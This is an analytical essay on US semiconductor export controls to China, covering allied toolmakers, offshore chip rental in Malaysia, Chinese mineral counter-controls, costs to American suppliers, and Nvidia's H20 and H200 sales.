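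Taiwan's exports fell in both categories, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry. Some of the lost chip sales were probably American companies' sales that customs would have recorded as Taiwanese exports, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

Bonnet and colleagues also express their results as taxes and subsidies. If a 1 per cent rise in price cuts exports by 5 per cent, a 21.6 per cent fall in exports is equivalent to an export tax of 4.3 per cent. The gain for foreign toolmakers is equivalent to a subsidy of 13.2 per cent. These are averages over whole categories, and the tax figure in particular combines buyers who face very different restrictions. A Chinese laboratory that wants Nvidia's best accelerator faces a ban, while a carmaker buying ordinary chips may face no restriction.

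### How much of the shift did the controls cause?

Some of the extra Chinese equipment purchases were probably stockpiling. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, and Chinese fabs that saw these coming had a reason to order early. China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of December 2022.

If fabs were only buying early, imports should have fallen later. The data end too soon to test this, in August 2024 at the latest and in December 2023 for South Korea. Brown and Khan estimate that 89 of ASML's NXT:1980i machines reached China in 2025, which suggests that buying continued, at least for lithography.

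Chinese industrial policy is another possible cause of the rise. If Beijing was paying for new fabs as Washington restricted the machines used in them, Chinese demand for those machines would have risen anyway. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand within broader product groups, the estimated rise fell from 66 to about 37 per cent, or a little over $6 billion a year. The smaller estimate is probably safer to use, and it is still large.

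Customs data record the country a machine leaves, not the nationality of the company that sells it. Applied Materials has factories in Singapore and Lam Research has one in Malaysia, so American companies may account for some of the increase in Singapore's exports. Sales from these factories cannot explain the rise in European and Japanese exports, and Malaysia's exports to China did not clearly change.

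The data also record only a machine's first destination. Equipment exports from the six non-American exporters to Southeast Asia rose by 21 to 36 per cent, depending on the method. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but others may have equipped new factories in the region. American equipment exports to Southeast Asia showed no such rise.

### Removing American parts

US export rules can apply to a foreign product because it contains American parts. The de minimis rule exempts the product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value. For most goods bound for China, the limit is 25 per cent.

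Suppose a Japanese company sells a machine to Chinese fabs for $10 million, of which $3 million is controlled American parts. The American share is 30 per cent, so the machine needs a US licence. If the company replaces $600,000 worth of those parts with Japanese ones, the share falls to 24 per cent and the de minimis rule exempts the machine, although Japan's own controls may still apply.

If a Japanese company spends $15 million redesigning a machine to remove American parts and sells 50 machines, the redesign adds $300,000 to the cost of each. If the company earns $2 million on each machine, the redesign is easily worth the money. The American parts supplier loses $30 million in sales, and more if the Japanese company uses the new design for customers elsewhere. Those sales are unlikely to return when the control ends, because restoring the American parts would take another redesign.

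Washington can lower the limit on controlled American content. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers American items built into foreign goods with no de minimis exception, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A limit of zero makes it much harder to design out American parts, but a manufacturer that still wants Chinese customers then has to remove every controlled part, whereas before it could stop once controlled content was down to 24 per cent.

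The foreign direct product rule also limits design-out. It covers even accelerators with no American parts, because almost every advanced fab uses American machines. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) reports that an average fab contains about 1,200 tools. To make chips free of US rules, TSMC would have to replace much of its equipment and risk losing its American customers.

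When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and several other partners. A Japanese toolmaker can therefore gain more from designing US technology out of its products than a Taiwanese fab can. Trade data cannot show how many toolmakers have done this, because customs records do not list the parts inside a machine.

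Reinsch uses "design-out" more broadly, to include cases where a Chinese fab replaces American machines with those of any other country. He considers deposition, etching, inspection and testing tools most at risk, because American companies have capable rivals in all four. ASM International, for example, has more than half of the market for tools that deposit films one atomic layer at a time. He also argues that the effect spreads to older, uncontrolled products, because buyers fear future rules and suppliers want to avoid legal trouble.

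He advises restricting technology that only the United States and its allies can supply, such as EUV machines, and seeking allied agreement before restricting the rest. Bonnet and colleagues also favour joint controls. But allies take months to agree, and Chinese fabs can buy heavily in the meantime, as they seem to have done in 2023.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

AI developers can move their computing abroad much more easily than a fab can move its production. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), said that Chinese companies competing at the cutting edge needed better chips than older Nvidia and domestic ones, so they rented them in Southeast Asia.

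In one reported case, Chinese engineers took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, developed AI models there on American chips and planned to take the models back to China (Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025)). No chips entered China, so customs officers had no shipment to stop. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring companies to get permits to export American AI chips or send them through the country. The permits make smuggling harder but do not prevent Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

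Malaysia gained the most from this business. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Of the 117 data centre projects Malaysia has approved, 55 are in operation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), although the country is often said to have 117 data centres.

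Nobody has published a reliable figure for the Chinese share. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with most of Malaysia's data centres. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said that TikTok had less than 40 per cent of the company's bookings and used them for general-purpose processors, not AI chips. Four of DayOne's five largest customers were not Asian companies.

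Renting chips offshore probably slowed the growth of a separate Chinese technology system. A Chinese laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in Johor keeps writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and has less reason to help Huawei fix its own software. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the November rule would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, but leave Chinese chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market".

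The chipmakers cannot take full advantage of this yet, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Triolo thought supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027. Until then, the rule should mainly reduce the computing power available to Chinese laboratories. Its effect on domestic substitution would come later, as extra demand pays for new capacity and more developers learn CANN.

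### First reactions to the November rule

Malaysia's government chose to comply with US rules. The trade minister, Johari Ghani, asked Washington what the licences would cover, and told data centre operators that they should not operate in Malaysia if they were unwilling to follow the rules. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related organisations. Malaysia then told its investment agency to warn data centres against hosting or serving any of the seven.

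Lenders became more cautious. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his bank had paused new data centre deals and expected three to six months of uncertainty. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid put their stock market listings on hold, and AirTrunk postponed a US$1.5 billion fundraising in Singapore. The rule may have contributed to these decisions, but the companies did not publicly blame it.

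Estimates of the damage vary widely. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, he said, and half of the capacity was meant for Chinese clients. Lee Ting Han, the Johor government official responsible for investment, expected some delays but no widespread cancellations. Both were guessing within days of the rule's publication, without knowing how much capacity Chinese AI companies rented.

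Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to remain strong but to shift towards American customers, The Business Times reports. American cloud companies that struggle to build quickly at home could use the land and electricity that operators had reserved for Chinese tenants. If they do, Malaysia's losses will come mostly from the switch between tenants.

Chinese companies could also rent the same chips from a data centre in the United States. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule does not cover chips inside the country because nobody has exported them. But Washington could order the supplier to stop at any time, which makes renting there a poor basis for a long-term plan.

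### China's own export controls

China has answered some American chip rules with its own export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for that month's wider chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, so American buyers had few alternatives. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

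China's controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals, did more damage. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent (The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency). In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants, according to Jackson's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (2025). China imposed these controls during a dispute over tariffs, so the chip controls were at most a partial cause.

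China's October 2025 package is more closely connected to chip policy. It came within weeks of the US rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates, and its design resembled the American system. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product that contained more than 0.1 per cent Chinese material, or that relied on Chinese technology for mining or processing rare earths (Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025)). For a $10 million machine, the Chinese threshold would have been $10,000, which a few magnets could exceed, compared with a usual American limit of $2.5 million.

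Under a truce that Trump and Xi then reached in South Korea, China suspended the October package and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. Both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027. The escalation directly set back supporters of the controls, because the United States gave up one of its own chip restrictions, at least temporarily, to keep rare earths flowing. China's April licensing rules stayed in force, and in November 2026 American officials were still urging China to deliver what it had promised.

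The AI controls that Beijing drafted in October 2026 are part of a list of controls on 40 technologies, in fields where Chinese companies have recently become strong. ChinaTalk counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. The bans include AI models trained on what Beijing classes as "core data" and agents for highly sensitive uses such as defence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

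These AI controls probably give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do. A carmaker without magnets has to stop production, but a company that loses access to the next Chinese AI model can keep using the open-weight version it has already downloaded or pay for an American one. The 12 solar technologies on the list may matter more to foreign manufacturers, because China dominates that industry.

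The draft came a month before the American rule on remote access, so it cannot be retaliation for that rule. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later the ministry extended the pause on the minerals ban, which suggests that it wanted to preserve the truce.

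### Paying for a second supply of minerals

Chinese counter-controls give other countries a reason to replace Chinese suppliers, just as American controls give China a reason to replace American ones. The United States has signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and others. At a summit with India, Australia and Japan in November 2026, Trump promoted further deals to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier".

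A second supply chain works like insurance. If refining rare earths outside China costs a country's manufacturers an extra $200 million a year, and a cut-off would cost them $5 billion, the extra expense is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above 4 per cent a year. But each manufacturer would rather buy the cheaper Chinese product and let the others pay for the new refinery. Governments therefore usually have to provide subsidies or guaranteed prices, much as Beijing does for its toolmakers.

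News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* notes that new refineries take years and billions of dollars to build. A long truce could leave them without customers, but investors did not seem worried about this in October 2025. Shares in several rare earth companies listed in the United States rose by 3 to 7 per cent on the day China agreed to suspend its new controls. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the repeated short extensions since then have given manufacturers little reason to depend on Chinese supply again.

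## What the controls cost the countries that impose them

American chip companies lose revenue whenever a control cuts off a Chinese customer. If this leaves them with less to spend on research, the loss matters for security as well as for shareholders, because the controls exist partly to protect the companies' technological lead.

### From lost sales to a smaller lead

The usual argument is that controls cut sales to China, which reduces profit and research spending and lets rivals catch up, but any of these steps may not happen. American toolmakers kept increasing their Chinese sales until 2024 by selling what the rules still allowed. If Chinese sales do fall, other customers may buy enough of the same product to keep total sales up. A company that earns less can maintain its research spending by borrowing or paying less to shareholders, and a government can add subsidies.

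The last step depends on what happens to rivals. A Chinese toolmaker that loses American parts and advisers may slow down more than its American competitor does. But Bonnet and colleagues found that European and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China rose after the US rules.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worst case, which it calls a "death spiral": lost revenue cuts research, the weaker products that result lose more sales, and research falls again. How far this could go depends on how much revenue research brings in. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research in 2024, according to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*. If that share stays the same, $1 of lost sales removes about 18 cents of research. Let *m* be the later sales that a company loses for each dollar it cuts from research. Then:

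total loss from $1 of sales = 1 + 0.177*m* + (0.177*m*)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.177*m*)

With *m* = 2, the total loss is $1.55. The losses grow without limit only if *m* is at least 5.65, the industry's average revenue per dollar of research. Companies usually cut their least promising projects first, so the real value of *m* should be well below that average. The feedback could therefore add substantially to the initial loss, but unlimited losses are unlikely for the industry as a whole. The danger is greater for a company barely large enough to stay at the leading edge, because missing one generation of products could push it out.

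### What happened to American suppliers

The best evidence on sales and profit comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the New York Fed study of broken supply relationships. It examines American companies whose Chinese customers the Bureau of Industry and Security had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It compares each supplier, from three years before the listing to three years after, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

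The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the three years they did not gain a significant number of customers in the United States, and the share of their customers in allied countries did not rise. Relative to the comparison companies, their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent, their operating profit by about a quarter and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Banks lent them less, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay.

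In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the level predicted from the wider market's movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 companies in the sample together lost about $130 billion. This total is a one-time fall that reflects profits investors expected the companies to lose over many years, so adding it to yearly losses would double-count the lost profits. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes the whole $130 billion to the chip rules of October 2022, but that figure covers listings in many industries between 2010 and 2022.

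The study provides limited evidence about the present controls. Its company accounts end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips, and its revenue and employment estimates leave out 17 suppliers whose share prices reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. With those suppliers included, the estimated effects are in the same direction but less precise.

Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the companies' long-term opportunities had changed little. They did not measure research spending. Their study therefore supports the claim that the controls lower profits, but the investment finding is a reason to doubt that lower profits necessarily lead to less research.

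*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that export controls can also reduce trade they don't restrict. It uses records of individual export transactions to study the restrictions Washington placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia, as intended. They also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. One possible reason is that exporting has fixed costs, such as sales staff and compliance lawyers, which are harder to justify when a company loses one of its markets.

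Russia bought far less American technology than China does, so the paper is a poor guide to the size of the effect for controls on China. But it does show that more companies are now exposed to such effects, because the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

In a 2026 survey of 175 members of the US-China Business Council, nearly half said US export controls or sanctions had affected them. About 61 per cent of those, or a little under three in ten of all respondents, said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors (Seth, in *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*). The council represents companies that want to sell in China, and companies with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

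### Estimating the cost of a complete break

In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that Cold War controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. The National Academies later acknowledged that nobody can completely separate the effect of controls from the effects of prices, exchange rates, quality and service.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* avoids this problem by assuming the size of the loss. It models a ban on all American chip sales to China, which goes far beyond present policy, and it comes from an organisation that wants Washington to keep chip controls to a minimum. China bought 24 per cent of the world's chips in 2024, worth $151 billion, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of them. The ban would therefore cost those companies $77 billion in sales in the first year.

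The other results are calculated from fixed ratios. If research spending stays at 17.7 per cent of revenue, it falls by almost $14 billion, or about a quarter of the industry's total. The industry has over 80,000 fewer direct jobs. After five years, the American share of world chip sales is 38 per cent instead of 48 per cent. ITIF also models a much milder case, in which export-control listings of particular companies remove a tenth of American sales to China. In that case, the first-year loss is $7.7 billion and research spending falls by just over 2 per cent.

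The $77 billion is best treated as an upper limit for the first year, because the model assumes that companies find no other buyer for any of the chips. It also leaves out chips that would go to other countries if manufacturers moved the assembly of phones and computers out of China. ITIF considers its assumption about research spending cautious, because companies usually cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue falls. That may be true in a slump, but the New York Fed's finding on investment suggests that companies protect some long-term spending.

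ITIF estimates that Chinese companies would pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost American sales, less than half as much as South Korean companies. The Chinese share of the world market after five years rises from 6.3 to 7.5 per cent. These figures give limited support to the fear that the lost sales would mainly build up Chinese chipmakers. But the model divides the sales according to existing market shares and leaves out both Chinese subsidies and the learning that comes with larger orders, so it probably understates the Chinese gain over longer periods.

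### Research spending rose during the AI boom

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign that the controls harmed research. It covers the 30 chip companies in a leading stock market index, based in the United States and allied countries, and uses their statements to investors to identify which ones each control affected. It then compares research spending in the two years before each control with spending in the two years after.

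After the October 2022 rules, the affected companies raised their research spending by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent. After Huawei's listing in 2019, both groups raised research spending by about 30 per cent. The companies affected by that listing increased their patent filings by 21 per cent, and the rest by 12 per cent.

The 2022 result is weak evidence of what the controls cost. The rules restricted AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most when demand for AI took off, as CSIS itself points out. If the boom alone would have raised their research spending by 80 per cent, the controls reduced that growth by 12 percentage points, but the comparison would still show these companies far ahead. The 2019 result is a better test because demand for AI did not benefit one group so much more than the other, though demand for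 electronics during the pandemic soon lifted the whole industry.

The two studies' findings are compatible. The New York Fed study covers suppliers in many industries, mostly in years when lost customers were hard to replace. The CSIS study covers large chip companies, some of which have had more orders than they could fill. Together, the studies suggest that controls reduce suppliers' profits in ordinary conditions, but that large, profitable chip companies have so far had enough money to keep expanding their research.

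That could change if they lost the Chinese market for many years. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that falling market share in China leaves less revenue for next-generation technology and could eventually undermine American competitiveness. Two years of data cannot rule this out.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's case shows how a large loss can go unnoticed. The table uses figures from its annual accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, so the figures for China include chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre abroad. They also include products such as gaming cards.

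| Financial year ending | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

In the last of these years, Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion while its sales to everyone else rose by $91 billion. But when Washington began to require licences for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments, because it had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers. It later earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under licence, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

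Nvidia began licensed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in mid-2026. The first shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July (The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). In the following quarter, sales of the H200 and related chips to China reached $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of total revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but did not give a reason.

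Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, with none from AI chips for Chinese data centres (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

### Why excess demand hides the cost

A company that already sells everything it can make loses little when it loses a customer. Let *K* be the number of chips a company can supply, *D* the demand from buyers outside China and *C* the Chinese demand that a control blocks. The number of sales lost is:

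lost sales = min(*K*, *D* + *C*) − min(*K*, *D*)

Suppose that the company can supply 100 chips and the control blocks demand for 20.

| Demand outside China | Sales without the control | Sales with the control | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

Nvidia roughly fits the top row. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if it could offer competitive products there, Fortune (2025) reported. Because supply was so tight, many of those sales would have taken chips from other buyers. Washington's licence terms for the H200 reflected the shortage by barring exports that would reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

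The true loss is still more than zero, because extra bidders push up prices and a company that expected Chinese orders could, over two or three years, reserve more capacity at TSMC and buy more memory.

Analysts and Nvidia disagree about how long the shortage will protect the company. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. She knows Nvidia's orders better than any analyst, but she was trying to reassure investors days after Huang's departure.

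Weaker demand would come at a bad time for Nvidia. By late October it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). About $203 billion of that falls due in its next financial year, but at the present rate of sales its production costs are about $117 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, Nvidia could have to pay for about $86 billion of supplies it did not need.

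The excess demand of 2026 has postponed some of the cost of the control. If that excess demand ended, Chinese buyers would be very useful, but lifting the control would bring back only those who had not moved to Huawei. The postponed cost grows for as long as Chinese customers keep investing in alternatives.

Even so, Nvidia's research would be safe for some time. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. A slump would probably do more harm to research at smaller suppliers, which have lower profits and sell less to AI data centres.

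In a CSIS debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman argue that companies' relative position matters more than their lost sales, and that allies should impose the same restrictions so that foreign rivals cannot take American companies' customers. Joint controls would protect the American lead better than acting alone, but European and Japanese toolmakers would give up the extra Chinese orders they have been winning. Part of the cost would therefore move from American companies to allied ones.

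### How controls use up leverage

As long as China depends on American technology, Washington can threaten to withhold it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, traces this kind of power to the structure of global networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). It also needs laws and agencies that can make the companies at the hub obey.

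Farrell and Newman's main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The foreign direct product rule works in a similar way, with American toolmakers as the hub. Farrell and Newman also expected the targets of such power, and countries that feared becoming targets, to leave the network or build a way around the hub.

In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, calls the chip controls a "self-inflicted wound" because they make China more independent and so reduce American leverage. The think tank CNAS (2020) had already warned that US controls were losing their usefulness, because Washington still applied them as if American technology were overwhelmingly dominant.

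A rough calculation shows how quickly repeated threats can lose their force. Suppose that a cut-off would initially cost the target $50 billion, and Washington wants a concession that would cost the target $20 billion. Each time Washington makes the threat, the target replaces 30 per cent of the supplies it still depends on. The cost of a cut-off falls to $35 billion by the second threat and $24.5 billion by the third. By the fourth it is about $17 billion, less than the cost of the concession, so the target refuses.

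However, a government that holds back the threat still loses leverage if the target is already becoming independent. If dependence falls by 10 per cent a year without any threat, the harm drops below $20 billion in the ninth year. In a similar reply to Macchiavelli, Girishankar and Borman argue that the controls have gained time by slowing a drive for self-sufficiency that was already under way. On that view, much of the leverage would have disappeared anyway, so it was better to use it early.

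Another reply is that the controls were never mainly a bargaining tool. A government that wants to keep a rival's military AI behind its own does not intend to resume supply in return for concessions, so it loses little when the threat of cutting off supply becomes less effective. This answer fits the rules of October 2022 but not the brief restriction on chip design software in 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a warning and denied them almost nothing. Girishankar and Borman also object to using controls as a bargaining tool.

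Recent events suggest that leverage from finished chips has already shrunk. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, Financial Express reported, citing Reuters. Threatening to withhold a chip is unlikely to sway a government that is already blocking it. However, Beijing may have been holding the chips back partly to improve its negotiating position. Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips more than their government did, since several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

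Leverage from ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist should last longer because both are hard to replace. But the Dutch and Japanese governments control that supply, so Washington can threaten to cut it off only if they agree.

### Does cutting China off from Taiwan's fabs weaken deterrence?

China's dependence on Taiwan may also help keep the peace. The journalist Craig Addison called this idea the "silicon shield" in 2000. A war would probably stop production at TSMC, so China would damage its own economy by attacking if it relied on TSMC's chips. Ben Thompson bases his objection to the chip ban on this idea.

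The rivalry between the United States and China strengthens the argument. Destroying TSMC's fabs would hurt both countries if both depended on them, but if the United States gets the best AI chips from Taiwan and China gets none, the United States would lose a far larger share of its computing power than China would. A Chinese leader who feared falling permanently behind in AI might then see the loss of the fabs as an advantage.

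Two facts weaken this argument. The controls cover only part of what China buys from Taiwan. In 2025, for example, Xiaomi launched a phone with a processor that TSMC had made on a 3-nanometre process, and Chinese manufacturers still buy many other Taiwanese chips. Beijing also began trying to end its dependence on Taiwanese chips long before the controls, so the shield would have weakened without them, though perhaps more slowly.

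Losing Taiwanese chips would also be only part of the damage China suffered in a war, along with military losses, sanctions and lost trade. If it made up a tenth of the total damage Beijing expected, a control that halved China's dependence on those chips would lower the total by 5 per cent. This would matter only if Beijing was already close to deciding that an attack was worthwhile. Supporters of the controls can add that deterrence also depends on the military balance, and that denying China computing power may slow its development of AI weapons.

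The effect on deterrence also depends on the type of control. A ban on buying advanced chips from TSMC immediately reduces China's dependence on Taiwan, while a ban on chipmaking tools prolongs it, because Chinese fabs take longer to produce substitutes for the chips TSMC is still allowed to sell to China. Thompson's proposal to reopen the chip trade and tighten the tool controls is therefore consistent with his concern about Taiwan.

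## Whether substitution ends when a control is relaxed

Reopening the chip trade would restore China's dependence on American suppliers only if Chinese customers resumed buying from them. Washington relaxed its controls twice, for Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and for the more powerful H200 in 2026, and both times sales stayed far below what Nvidia had prepared for. These episodes are the best available evidence on whether substitution outlasts a control. But Beijing was discouraging or limiting purchases in both cases, so the episodes do not show what Chinese companies would have chosen freely.

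### The H20: a ban, a reversal and almost no sales

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a supercomputer, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). The same restriction applied to AMD's MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

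Chinese demand had been strong until then. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the new requirement and said it could not ship $2.5 billion more. It expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

The government reversed its policy that summer in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July, while Nvidia's annual report dates them to August. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that, at the end of August, the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if conditions eased.

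Meanwhile, Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying the chips. Fortune, citing Bloomberg and the Financial Times, reported that the pressure fell mainly on companies with government ties and that officials had asked whether the chips were a security risk. American politicians had been discussing back doors and kill switches for Nvidia's products. Observer calls the Chinese action a ban, which is stronger than the pressure Fortune describes.

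Nvidia later sold about $50 million of H20 chips, less than 1 per cent of the $7.1 billion it had sold or been about to ship in the quarter of the ban. The company said large orders "never materialised" because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition (Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*).

### The H200: large orders and few deliveries

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about six times the performance of the H20, but an eight-chip module was to cost about 1.5 million yuan, a quarter more than the H20 version. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times Nvidia's stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting.

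Beijing had not approved any of these purchases. Officials held emergency meetings and considered a rule that would tie each H200 purchase to a set ratio of Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). They also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Whether Beijing adopted the rule remains unconfirmed.

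The American conditions were also strict. Financial Express reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where it incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia received its first licence only in February 2026, for what the company called small amounts.

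In July 2026 The Information reported that Beijing would let companies import a limited number of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, repeats this report and adds an estimate of the chips held outside the mainland.

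| | H200 chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders, December 2025 | Over 2 million | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Planned shipments by mid-February 2026 | 40,000–80,000 | Reuters' unnamed sources; no sales by late February |
| Beijing's expected approvals, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| Licensed sales, quarter to July 2026 | Under 33,000 | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 a chip |
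| Licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | About 89,000 | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 a chip |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two unnamed sources |

The two sales figures are rough because they are based on the price reported in December 2025 and count all the revenue as H200 sales. Nvidia reported only a total for its Hopper series, which includes the H200. The figures add up to about 120,000 chips, which is within Beijing's reported limit and consistent with the report that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000.

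The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, but the company's licensed sales to China came to less than $3.3 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips, companies outside China may have bought them for resale, or the estimate may be wrong.

Nvidia (2026) confirms in its accounts for the quarter to July that the Chinese government restricted the sales and that Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licences to sell. The company took a $0.4 billion charge for unwanted H200 stock and supply commitments.

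On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced a halt to Hopper shipments. It has not explained the halt or said whether it is permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA. But Nvidia also had its own reasons to stop. Huang, the strongest advocate of sales to China, had left the week before, amid growing American scrutiny of the company's Chinese business, and Washington had issued its rule on remote access the day before the announcement.

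Nvidia also made less profit on these sales than on others because it could not pass the 25 per cent tariff on to its customers. The company said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to China lowered its profit margin. It normally keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, and the tariff would take a third of that if customs valued an H200 at its selling price. The halt is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies had lost interest.

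### Why did China buy so little?

Companies may have bought few foreign chips because the state told them not to, because they feared another American ban, or because domestic chips were good enough. If the state is holding purchases back, foreign chips should pile up at the border and sell at a high price inside the country. If domestic chips are good enough, companies should turn down foreign ones even when both governments allow the sale.

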